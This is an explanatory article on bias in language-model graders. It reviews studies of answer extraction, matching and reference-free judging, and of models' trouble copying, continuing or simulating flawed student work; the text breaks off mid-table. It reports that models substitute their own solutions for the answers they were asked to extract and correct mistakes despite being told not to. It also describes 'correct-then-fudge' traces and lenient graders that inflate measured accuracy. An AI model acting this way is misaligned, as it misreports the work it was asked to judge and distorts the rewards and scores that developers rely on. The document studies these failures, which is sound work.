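# How Seeing the Question Biases Language-Model Graders, and When Withholding It Helps

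## What graders decide and where the question enters

Automated grading means having a program score answers. Since about 2023 that program has often been a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. AI developers use language models to score other models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to decide which outputs earn a reward during training. Teachers and tutoring companies use them to grade student work. The grading model usually receives the question along with the answer. This is a source of bias because a model that can read the question can also solve it, and it can then end up judging its own solution instead of the answer it was given. Leaving the question out prevents some of these errors but causes others, and whether it helps depends mostly on what the model has to decide.

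A *grader*, or judge, is a language model that reads an answer and reports what the answer says, whether it is correct, or how good it is. The *candidate answer* is the answer under review, including any working that comes with it. The *reasoning trace* is that working, the written steps before the final answer. The *reference answer*, or answer key, is the answer the evaluation treats as correct, though it may be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, and they judged 16 of the supplied keys incorrect or physically defective. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model retains from training, as opposed to what its prompt contains. A grader without a key has only its parametric knowledge and its own working to go on. A grader with a key still has both,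 and they can bias its grading.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to a question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, a program can compare characters, but most questions have many correct answers because people can phrase the same fact in many ways. Multiple choice reduces the set to a single option, but a model can sometimes pick that option without seeing the question. A small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the answer options alone was right 83% of the time on a version of the TruthfulQA benchmark where guessing gives 50%. Evaluators therefore have reason to prefer free-form answers, which need a grader that can recognize different phrasings, such as a language model.

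### Five jobs

"Grading" covers at least five jobs, and published pipelines often run several of them in one prompt. It helps to distinguish them by whether the correct verdict could change if the question were replaced while the candidate's text and the answer key stayed the same. If it could, the grader needs to see the question; otherwise it doesn't.

*Answer extraction* means reporting which final answer a text gives, without judging whether it is right. Many pipelines still do this with pattern rules, which look for a phrase such as "the answer is" and take what follows. In a typical setup, described in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), patterns extract a mathematical answer, software normalizes its format, and a direct comparison with the key determines the score. Such rules fail when a model ignores the expected format, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language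 Models* (2024) warns that the resulting score mixes format compliance with correctness. Language models can handle more formats, though early ones were not very accurate. In *xFinder* (2024), which measured extraction as a separate task, GPT-4 scored between 66% and 80% on a varied set of responses.

Extraction rarely needs the question. A text that ends "so she pays $26" gives the answer $26 whatever the question was. The extraction prompt in *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, includes nothing about the item except the response, and Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, likewise gave their extractor only the reasoning trace. The question can be needed when a response works out both the length and the width of a field without saying which is its answer, or names the right organ in a multiple-choice anatomy question but never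 gives the letter. The second case requires only the list of options, though it is easy to see why a pipeline would send the whole question. The pipeline in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) passes each question and response together to a small model, gpt-4o-mini, which returns a single letter.

*Matching* is deciding whether the candidate's answer and the key mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues define it as equivalence "in the context of the question", and the context sometimes matters. If the key is "Washington", the answer "George Washington" is right for a question about presidents and wrong for one about states. Whether 3.14 matches π depends on how much precision the question demands. For most numerical answers, though, a grader needs little besides the key. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems where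 a rule-based checker supplies the ground truth. On a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 when it had the key and only 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the key. Matching works poorly when correct answers vary too much for one key to represent them. If the task is to give a graph that contains a cycle, comparing the response with a reference graph is hard and unnecessary, and checking the response directly is easier.

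That direct check is the job of *judging correctness without a reference*, which always requires the question. A grader can't tell whether "$26" is right without knowing what it is the price of. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a "reference-free verifier" as a function of the question, the trace and possibly further calls to the model that produced the trace, with no key, separate judge model or retraining. The grader may legitimately solve the problem itself, but its verdict can then depend heavily on its own solution. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected expert verdicts on 1,200 responses to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions and compared them with those of five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Without a correct key, the models agreed well with the experts only on questions the models could answer themselves.

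Checking the reasoning is separate from checking the answer, since bad reasoning can end in a good answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. It distinguishes validity from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects what the model relied on internally. A grader that has only the text can at most assess validity.

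How far apart are checking an argument and checking its answer? Yeadon and colleagues labelled 237 solutions that three recent models had written to 79 of the physics questions. In 130 both the answer and the working were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with an error somewhere in the working. They then scored eight graders by balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, where 0.5 is chance. With the problem in view and no key, a condition they call "blind", the graders averaged 0.637, and the best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 0.844. A mechanical rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the key would have scored 0.888. That rule beats every one of the graders while reading none of the reasoning and missing all 24 of the hidden errors. (Most of those errors were harmless, it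 should be said: side remarks, abandoned attempts, slips that did not affect the result. In only two of the 24 did the argument for the correct answer actually fail.)

A grader needs the question to catch some reasoning errors but not others. It can catch 7 × 8 = 54 without the question, but a step that misreads a condition in the question looks fine if the grader never saw that condition.

The last job is *testing whether the reasoning leads to its answer*, regardless of whether either is correct. Researchers have built two different tests for this. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of flawed student working that would end in a given wrong answer. They measure *forward consistency* by removing the final answer from the working, giving a model the problem and the remaining steps, and instructing it to continue without correcting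 anything. The working passes if the model arrives at the student's wrong answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure *sufficiency of reasoning*. They delete every explicit mention of the answer from a trace t, which leaves a cleaned trace t′. A second model then predicts the answer twice, once from t′ together with the question q and once from t′ alone. Writing ŷ for the prediction:

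SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

If the trace is complete, the question should add nothing. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can leave out steps and still score 1.

The sufficiency test checks whether the reader can do without the question. In the forward consistency test, the question is mainly useful for supplying facts that the student used but did not write down. It also lets the model solve the problem afresh, which capable models often did in Ikram and colleagues' experiments, contrary to their instructions.

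### One shirt, five verdicts

A shop cuts the price of a $40 shirt by 25%, then takes a further 10% off. What does the shirt cost? The first cut brings it to $30 and the second to $27. The candidate writes: "25% and 10% make 35%. 35% of $40 is $14. So the shirt costs $26."

A faithful extractor reports $26. The program compares this with the key, $27, and marks the candidate wrong. If the extractor instead solves the problem and reports its own result, $27, the program marks the candidate right, and nobody can detect the substitution from the final score. This does more harm in training than a wrong entry in a results table. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that extraction and checking rules help determine which outputs a model learns from. Here the model would earn a reward for adding the discounts.

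The same habit does different things in the other jobs:

| Job | Faithful grader | Grader that solves the problem and goes by its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | $26 | $27 |
| Matching, correct key ($27) | No match | No match, unless its own $27 takes the candidate's place |
| Matching, faulty key ($26) | Match | No match |
| Judging without a key | Wrong | Wrong |
| Checking the reasoning | The second discount applies to $30, not $40 | Same error, if it goes back to the candidate's steps |
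| Forward consistency | $26 | $27 |

A grader needs to be able to solve the problem when it judges correctness or checks the reasoning, but that ability gets in the way when its task is to report an answer or follow a key. The row with the faulty key is a borderline case. A grader that overrules the key gets the shirt problem right but doesn't do the task it was assigned, and whoever runs the benchmark may or may not want that.

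Each line of the candidate's arithmetic is correct: 25 plus 10 is 35, 35% of 40 is 14, and 40 minus 14 is 26. The solution is wrong only because the word "further" in the question means that the second discount applies to the already reduced price. If the shop had taken both discounts off the original price, the same text would have been a correct solution. In the swap test, changing the question this way reverses the verdict on the reasoning but leaves the extracted answer at $26.

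The shirt example also shows a complication in the sufficiency measure. If "$26" is deleted from the candidate's text, a reader without the question will still subtract 14 from 40 and get $26. If the reader also has the question, it may solve the problem itself and answer $27. The two predictions then differ, so the trace scores 0, even though it led unambiguously to its answer. Yu and colleagues read a low score as a sign of vague reasoning, but when a trace is clear and wrong, a low score could equally mean that the reader corrected it.

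### What substitution does to a score

One shirt does not matter much. A benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions, and a toy model shows roughly how such errors add up. It is an illustration only and comes from no study. Let a be the candidate's true accuracy. Suppose the extractor ignores the stated answer on a random fraction λ of the questions and reports its own solution there, and suppose that solution is right with probability s, independently of the candidate. Then

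measured accuracy = (1 − λ)a + λs.

When λ = 0.1 and s = 0.9, a candidate that is truly right 60% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 63%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 36%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 27. Each score shifts by λ(s − a), where a is the candidate's true accuracy, so it moves towards the extractor's own accuracy, s. Weak candidates gain the most, while a candidate that is better than the extractor scores below its true accuracy, with 95% becoming 94.5%.

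The ranking of systems would survive if λ were the same for all of them, but there is no particular reason why it should be. An extractor may well fall back on its own solution more often when responses are long or badly formatted. Suppose it does so on 2% of a tidy system's answers and 20% of a messy one's, with s still at 0.9. If their true accuracies are 60% and 58%, they will be measured as 60.6% and 64.4%, which reverses their order. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) had a similar concern in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, where they compared a model with versions of itself that they had pushed towards longer reasoning. They extracted answers with pattern rules instead of a small language model because small models often inferred the correct answer from their own knowledge, which would have hidden cases where the reasoning changed but the answer stayed wrong.

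The assumption of independence also seems doubtful, since models with similar training tend to fail on similar questions. But the average doesn't depend on it. As long as substitution is random, the substituted answers are right at rate s however much the mistakes overlap. The overlap affects how many individual verdicts are wrong. With a = 0.6, s = 0.9 and independent mistakes, the extractor succeeds where the candidate fails on 36% of questions and fails where the candidate succeeds on 6%. Substitution on a random tenth of questions then gives 3.6 points of undeserved credit and 0.6 points of undeserved loss. If the extractor fails only where the candidate also fails, the figures are 3 points and zero, so the net gain is 3 points in both cases.

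The extractor probably doesn't substitute its own answers at random. It seems more likely to depart from the text when it has spotted a mistake. If it substitutes only where the candidate is wrong and its own solution is right, and does so on a fraction μ of those questions, measured accuracy becomes a + μd, where d is the share of all questions on which the candidate fails and the extractor succeeds. The size of the error then depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose the extractor and the candidate each solve 60% of the questions, and μ = 0.25. If their mistakes are independent, d is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the candidate scores 66%. If they fail on exactly the same questions, d is zero, and the candidate scores its true 60%. Two equally accurate candidates can therefore score six points apart, with the lower score going to the one whose mistakes match the extractor's.

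When the grader judges correctness without a key, a candidate answer benefits from resembling the one the grader would give. A grader that would have added the two discounts passes $26. Krumdick and colleagues found that when GPT-4o used its own responses as the key for questions it could not answer, its agreement with the experts fell from 0.86 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

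## How models correct flawed work they were asked to follow or copy

*Auto-correction* means replacing a wrong step or answer with a right one when the task was to follow, copy or report it, as when an extractor changes a wrong $26 to the correct $27. Such corrections are easier to measure when a model has to finish a wrong solution, because they show up in its answer. Ikram and colleagues did this in their forward consistency test. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable Claude model they tested, reached the right answer on 70.4% of problems where it was told to continue from a student's mistake.

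### Continuing a student's mistake

The problems come from MathDial, a collection of tutoring examples built around mathematical word problems. GPT-3.5-turbo generated the examples, so the students are simulated. Each of the 587 test items has a problem, a student's flawed working and the wrong answer it led to. Ikram and colleagues masked the answer by cutting the last line or two of the working. They then prompted the model to play the student and finish the working, and told it several times not to make corrections, once with the words "preserving all mistakes".

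Write aᵢ⁻ for the student's wrong answer to item i, aᵢ⁺ for the correct answer and âᵢ for the answer the model reaches. The result is a *consistent match* if âᵢ = aᵢ⁻, a *correct-answer match* if âᵢ = aᵢ⁺, and a *neither match* if the model ends up somewhere else. The rates are shares of all N items, for example

consistent match rate = (1/N) Σᵢ [âᵢ = aᵢ⁻],

where the bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

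The study tested ten models by prompting alone, once without examples and once with five hand-picked examples of the task. It also tested an eleventh model, which the researchers had fine-tuned. The table gives most of the results, with arrows pointing from the result without examples to the result with five. The gpt-oss models are open-weight models from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, and Gemma is Google's open-weight family.

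| Model | Student's answer (%) | Correct answer (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.4 → 51.8 | 32.9 → 38.7 | 26.7 → 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 → 52.3 | 34.4 → 39.4 | 25.6 → 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.8 → 32.2 | 48.9 → 64.7 | 15.3 → 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6 → 25.7 | 70.4 → 70.7 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 50.6 → 55.5 | 22.7 → 31.0 | 26.7 → 13.5 |
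| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.5 → 57.8 | 23.0 → 28.1 | 30.5 → 14.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 50.6 → 60.6 | 20.3 → 24.5 | 29.1 → 14.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 49.9 → 61.7 | 17.9 → 22.3 | 32.2 → 16.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 42.2 → 48.9 | 31.7 → 27.8 | 26.1 → 23.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.6 → 55.4 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 14.7 → 12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |

Ikram and colleagues conclude that a more capable model does not necessarily follow a flawed solution better. The Claude results fit this, since the two Opus models correct far more than the two Sonnets. But those models differ in much besides capability, and the other families don't show the same pattern clearly. The smaller gpt-oss model follows the student a little more often than the larger one in five of six settings and ties in the sixth, and extra reasoning effort has no consistent effect on either. When the Gemma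 models are given no examples, the largest follows the student most faithfully and corrects slightly less often than the smallest. So a model that can solve the problem won't necessarily do so when asked to follow a flawed solution. Something about how Anthropic trained the Opus models may also matter, but we can't identify it from this study.

With the five examples, Sonnet 4.6 reached both the student's answer and the correct answer more often, and gave fewer stray answers. Corrections went up in 12 of the 14 comparisons in the full results. Among runs that ended on either the student's answer or the correct one, the correct answer's share fell from 46% to 43% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 77% to 73% for Opus 4.6, stayed at 29% for gpt-oss-20b at low effort, and rose from 58% to 67% for Opus 4.5. The examples seem to have helped the models finish the calculation but done little to make them follow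 the student's work instead of correcting it. Adding a persona to the prompt reduced corrections by the two Sonnet models, but only by five or six points.

A model that gives the correct answer may not have corrected the student's work. If the student's only mistake was in the lines the researchers cut, a faithful continuation gives the right answer, and the study doesn't report how many items fit this description. But such items can hardly account for most of the Opus 4.6 result. The fine-tuned Llama model recovered the student's wrong answer on 70.2% of the same items, so the remaining steps usually contained enough information to infer it. Therefore, on at least 48.6% of the items, the Llama model recovered the student's answer and Opus 4.6, without examples, did not.

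That Llama model has 3 billion parameters and was trained to continue flawed student work on 2,220 other MathDial items. An inability to solve the problems is probably not the main reason it rarely corrects mistakes, because Belitsky and colleagues found that the same model, without this extra training, scored 69% on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. Ikram and colleagues report no forward consistency score for the model before the training, so it is hard to tell how much the training changed. GPT-3.5-turbo produced the errors in both the training and test items, so the Llama model may have learned what those mistakes look like and could do worse on work by real students.

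The experiment doesn't show how much seeing the problem contributed to these results, because every condition included it in the prompt. (The paper at one point describes the fine-tuned model as working "solely" from the flawed reasoning, but the formula for its prediction also takes the problem as an input.) Without the problem, a model could still correct arithmetic slips, and it could often guess the problem from the working. It might also produce more stray answers. Measuring the problem's contribution would require rerunning the 587 items without it. Later sections cover experiments that compare graders with and without the question on other tasks.

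### Inventing a mistake to fit an answer

The test was one step in building a collection of wrong solutions, several for each wrong answer, that developers could use to test tutoring software. Ikram and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem, its correct answer and the wrong answer to aim for, and told it to write as a confident seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake and never reconsiders. The prompt banned words such as "wait", "actually" and "oops". If no single plausible mistake led to the target, the model could reply that the answer was unreachable.

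Often the model solved the problem anyway. In one item Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3 to taste a stew, and she then has 12. The package held 10, and the target answer was 4. Sonnet 4 set up x − 3 + 5 = 12 and found x = 10. It then wrote that since Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4. There is no 6 in the problem. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern *correct-then-fudge*. In another example the model worked out the correct 18, wrote "Wait, that's not right" in spite of the ban, and replaced 12 ÷ 2 × 3 with 12 × 3 ÷ 2, which it said was 36. (It is 18 again.)

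The researchers asked for twelve attempts at each item and ended up with 26,584 traces. Twelve attempts at all 2,220 training items would make 26,640, so the model seems to have opted out at most 56 times and forced the answer the rest of the time.

Two models then filtered the traces. The first, gpt-oss-120b, rated how typical each trace was of a seventh-grader, from 1 to 5. It gave an automatic 1 to any trace that reached the correct answer and then switched to the target, or that altered the arithmetic to reach the target. It rated 67.3% of the traces 5 and 23.8% of them 1. The fine-tuned Llama model applied the forward consistency test, which only 42.9% passed. This test should be good at catching a last-minute switch. Even without its last sentence, the spoons trace concludes that x = 10, so a reader following its reasoning would have no reason to answer 4.

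Ikram and colleagues take the gap between 67.3% and 42.9% as evidence that a trace can look believable and still not lead to its answer. That is likely true of some traces, but the Llama model's misses could account for much of the gap. It recovers only 70.2% of the wrong answers from MathDial's original student work. If it recovered answers from sound traces at that rate and never passed an unsound one, a pass rate of 42.9% would mean that about 61% of the traces were sound. The realism rating is also imperfect. One trace that survived both filters concerns a driver with 90 miles and one hour to go. It calculates that he needs to average 90 miles per hour but then gives 60 as the answer because he "already drove at 60 mph", which looks very much as if the reasoning was forced to fit the answer. After the filters and the removal of near-duplicates, 3,453 traces remained, covering 1,848 questions.

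### Copying and describing student work

Models occasionally correct a mistake even when asked only to copy it, which should be easier than continuing from it because the wrong number is already on the page. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, by having GPT-4.1-mini transcribe the handwriting and a second model call grade the transcript. One student had written 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed that page three times, and on the third run it wrote 3 + 2 = 5. A grader that sees only that transcript can't detect the student's error.

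An instruction not to correct mathematical errors stopped these repairs on repeated runs of the same page, and across the whole project repairs remained in fewer than 2% of samples. That figure counts all samples, including the many with nothing to repair. If one solution in five contained an error, repairs could have affected up to 10% of the flawed solutions. The study also gives no overall rate without the instruction, so it is unclear how much the instruction helped.

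In one of the remaining repairs, a student working on the sum of 2ⁿ⁻¹/3ⁿ⁺³ wrote 3⁴⁻¹ in the denominator for n = 4, and the model transcribed it as 3⁴⁺³, which the formula requires. The model could have taken the right exponent from the problem in the prompt or from the formula on the student's page. Leaving the problem out of the prompt would have had a drawback, since Yu, Liu and colleagues found it important for reading messy handwriting. The same use of context that changed a 6 to a 5 also restored parentheses that a student had left out of (2/3)ⁿ. The researchers counted that restoration as a success, whereas Mathpix, a transcription program that reads more literally, garbled the page and the student lost a point for it. The notation without parentheses was ambiguous and the 6 was legible, but a model that uses context to interpret writing won't always limit its corrections to ambiguous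 cases.

A plain instruction nearly worked here but failed with Opus 4.6. One plausible reason is that a model copying the work only has to reproduce the wrong number, while a model continuing it has to come up with the next wrong number itself. This is a guess, because the models and tasks differ in other ways too.

Describing a student's work leaves more room for assumptions than transcribing it. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models that can read images about 2,030 images of schoolchildren's handwritten mathematics. Each image shows the problem next to the student's response. All 11 models did worse on flawed work than on correct work. On questions about what the student had drawn or written, the gap between flawed and correct responses to the same problem was 6 to 10 percentage points. The gap remained when one of the researchers redrew a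 sample of the images by hand to remove smudges and blur.

To find out why, Lucy and colleagues checked whether four of the models' wrong descriptions of flawed work would have been right for students who had solved the problem. Between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 35% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of them would have been. For example, one student drew 12 squares to stand for cups of red paint, and the model reported 9, the number in a correct drawing. The researchers suggest that models are biased toward correct mathematics because developers train them mostly on it and compare them on how well they solve problems. This bias explains at most some of the errors, because about two thirds of the wrong descriptions didn't match a correct solution and the study doesn't estimate how many of the rest matched by chance.

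### Extracting an answer

There is less evidence about answer extraction, the task closest to everyday grading. Several research teams mention, usually in an appendix explaining why they chose a different method, that their extractors answered the question themselves, but none measured how often this happened.

The earliest of these reports, from the beginning of 2024, is Khatun and Brown's *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024). They needed to know which letter each of 26 small models had chosen. In a hand check, a script of pattern rules was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT only 66%. ChatGPT sometimes answered the original question instead of reporting the model's choice. Its 34% error rate includes other mistakes too, so it is only an upper limit on how often this happened.

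Belitsky and colleagues, whose small extractors also supplied their own answers, blamed the models' size but lacked the resources to run a larger one. However, using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and reports that it "can occasionally answer the question itself" when a response is unclear. The experiment capped responses at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so some probably broke off before reaching an answer. GPT-4o would then have had no answer to extract and a question it could easily solve. The researchers removed the question from GPT-4o's prompt.

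Similarly, on the calculus quizzes, GPT-4.1-mini sometimes produced a complete solution for an answer box that was blank or nearly blank. If unclear or missing answers cause this, systems with untidy output will benefit most, as the messy system did in the earlier example.

Pattern rules avoid the problem but make other errors. For arithmetic, Belitsky and colleagues took the last number in the output, which may belong to a closing remark. For multiple-choice questions, they added the words "So the correct choice is" to the response, let the model under test continue, and searched the result with 12 patterns. If nothing matched, they made the model produce one of the valid letters, so even a meaningless response received an answer. They say that errors in reading off the letter were still common. But a rule that picks out the last number has no information about the right answer, so there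 is no particular reason for its mistakes to favor that answer, as there is for a language model's.

### When the correction is wanted

A model that extracts information again from the source, instead of copying the flawed text it was given, makes an error only if someone wants to know what that text contained. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) describes a system at the software company Box that extracts fields such as the parties and the effective date from contracts. A grader receives the document, the list of fields and the extracted values, scores each value from 0 to 1, and corrects any mistakes it finds. The first model's mistakes don't need to be preserved, because the purpose is to report what is in the contract.

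Han and Jalagam tested this on a public set of contracts that legal experts had labeled. The grader's values matched the experts' labels 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the first model's. On hard cases the difference was larger, 76.6% compared with 61.1%. They suggest that checking a proposed value is easier than finding one from scratch. That may be so, but some of the gain could come from reading the document twice, and they don't report how well a second reading would have done without the proposed values. Feeding the first round of values into a second extraction led to only a small improvement. On a combined measure of precision and recall, one model went from 0.80 to 0.81 and another from 0.82 to 0.84.

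Box also uses the grader's scores to monitor the live system's quality, since privacy rules prevent it from logging customers' documents. The grader seems to err towards leniency, which matters for this use. In the contract test, its values agreed with the first model's 86.3% of the time, although the first model was right only 73.3% of the time. Using agreement with the grader as a measure of accuracy would therefore overestimate the first model's accuracy by 13 points, and by 17 on the hard cases. The grader fixed many of the first model's errors but accepted many others, possibly because it had seen the proposed values before it read the contract.

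## Why models struggle to give wrong answers on purpose

Leaving someone else's mistake uncorrected, as a grader must, is similar to making a mistake on purpose, because both require a model to hold back an answer it could give. Researchers have studied deliberate mistakes more closely, mainly because they want simulated students for training teachers and testing tutoring software. Their experiments help explain why models correct errors even when told not to.

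Writing a convincing wrong answer on purpose takes more work than writing a correct one. In the shirt problem, the model first has to avoid $27, which usually requires working it out. Then it has to pick a wrong answer that someone might actually give. $26 is plausible because it comes from adding the discounts, but no obvious mistake leads to $31. Finally, the model has to write steps that lead to $26 without contradicting each other or passing through the right answer. The correct-then-fudge traces failed at this last step because the model wrote out the correct solution and then had to depart from it.

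*Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) examined how two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, write three wrong options for each of 429 school mathematics questions from the learning platform Eedi. The models typically solved the problem correctly, described some possible misconceptions, worked through them, and chose among the results. When DeepSeek had to answer without reasoning, an average of 0.39 of its three "wrong" options per question were correct. With reasoning, this fell to 0.02, and the share of wrong options written by teachers that it reproduced rose from 34% to 52%.

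The models simulated errors fairly well, and most of their remaining failures came from solving the problem incorrectly or choosing badly among the candidates. Knowing the correct answer helps a model write wrong ones. Giving the models that answer improved their match with the human-written options by 8%.

### Getting half the questions wrong

In the simplest version of the task, the wrong answers don't have to be plausible or coherent. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against habits models pick up in training. In the 186 prompts in the "Deliberately Incorrect Answers" category, the model must answer a given number of easy questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. One prompt lists ten questions, such as which planet is the largest and who wrote *Hamlet*, with the instruction "you can only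 get 5 of them correct".

The study tested 22 models from 2025 or earlier. A language model scored the answers, after adjustments that brought its agreement with human experts to 98% in validation. Here are some of the results for this category, out of 100:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 97.1 |
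| GPT-5, high effort | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 58.4 | 94.6 |
| o4-mini | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0 | 26.2 |

Zhang and colleagues blame this difficulty on fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on example answers. The people who write those examples aim for correct, tidy text and almost never write a wrong answer on purpose. The researchers call the result "cognitive inertia", meaning that models fall back on the usual kind of answer even when the prompt rules it out.

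This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't test it directly. The best evidence for it is that models that reason before answering do much better than models that don't, as with the two versions of Qwen3-235B. But developers fine-tune the reasoning models too, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference. A proper test would give the same prompts to one model before and after fine-tuning, but the study doesn't include such a pair.

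The wording of the prompts may also have lowered some models' scores. "You can only get 5 of them correct" could also mean that the questions are hard. When ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Thinking was told it could answer only one of five questions correctly, it answered all five correctly. Seven of the 22 models scored at least 15 points higher in Chinese than in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.5 and the Qwen3 thinking model do better in Chinese because Chinese developers made them, but Claude 4 Sonnet also scored higher in Chinese, with 95 compared to 79 in English. A model that can give wrong answers on request in one language can presumably do so in the other, so the low English scores may partly reflect how the models interpreted the prompts.

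Another category in the benchmark is closer to grading. One of its prompts contains a passage that credits *The Hound of the Baskervilles* to H. G. Wells, and the model has to name the author the passage gives, without correcting it. English scores in this category ranged from 46 to 85. Not every lost point came from a correction, because the category also includes odd formatting requests, such as adding a letter to the end of every word.

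### Inability or reluctance?

A model might fail at these tasks because it can't produce a suitable wrong answer, or because training has made the right answer so likely that the model gives it anyway. A better prompt or a little training might fix the second problem, while the first would call for a more capable model.

One way to tell them apart is to sample many answers. When Zhang and colleagues kept the best of 32 attempts at each prompt, four of the five models scored about 90 or more on the whole benchmark. They conclude that the tasks are within the models' abilities. That seems right for most of the benchmark, but a model given 32 attempts can also succeed by luck, particularly when the task is to get an exact number of questions wrong.

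The kind of failure also helps show its cause, because a model that can't simulate a mistake should give various wrong answers, while a reluctant one should keep giving the right answer. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026) recorded both kinds of answer. The study gave 13 models 60 questions about what a short Python program prints, along with a description of a beginner's misconception, and told them to answer as someone who holds it. Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that fits the misconception 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.0%. Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model specialized in programming, chose it 45.0% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.3% of the time. Its reasoning began by assuming the misconception, then broke off and solved the problem.

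That looks like reluctance, and Yeltekin and Bauer attribute it to training on large amounts of correct code. The result for the general-purpose Qwen3 of the same size supports this, since it chose the misconception answer 86.7% of the time. However, the pattern reverses among the smallest models, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-coder chose it 53.4% of the time and its general-purpose counterpart 38.3%, so training on code can't fully explain the results. The highest scores also need qualifying, because half of the questions were true or false. On those, a model only has to avoid the right answer, and any failure means it gave the right answer.

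Still, the best current models can choose a wrong answer when the prompt describes the mistake and lists the options. That skill seems to be a poor guide to whether a model can keep to someone else's flawed working. Claude 4 Opus scored above 90 on deliberately incorrect answers and gpt-oss-120b scored below 35, yet gpt-oss-120b was far better than a later Opus model, 4.6, at continuing a student's mistake. The comparison isn't clean, because it uses two different Opus versions.

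### Holding on to a mistake

A simulated student also has to keep a misconception while a teacher responds to it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tests whether models do this. The researchers gave each model a problem and a wrong answer, told it to play the student who had given that answer, and then gave it one of three kinds of feedback. *Targeted* feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer. *Misaligned* feedback addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics. *Generic* feedback only says that the answer is wrong.

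Suppose a student thinks that ½ + ¼ is 2/6, having added the tops and the bottoms separately. Advice about common denominators should help, and advice about multiplication shouldn't. Do and colleagues call a simulator *faithful* to the misconception if it changes its mind in the first case and not in the second. They measure this with the *Selective Flip Score*:

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G),

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 1 means that it switches only when the feedback addresses the misconception, and 0 means that, on average, targeted feedback makes no difference.

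The table shows the results with the basic prompt on Malrule, a set of arithmetic problems whose wrong answers come from documented error patterns.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
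| Qwen3 80B, thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
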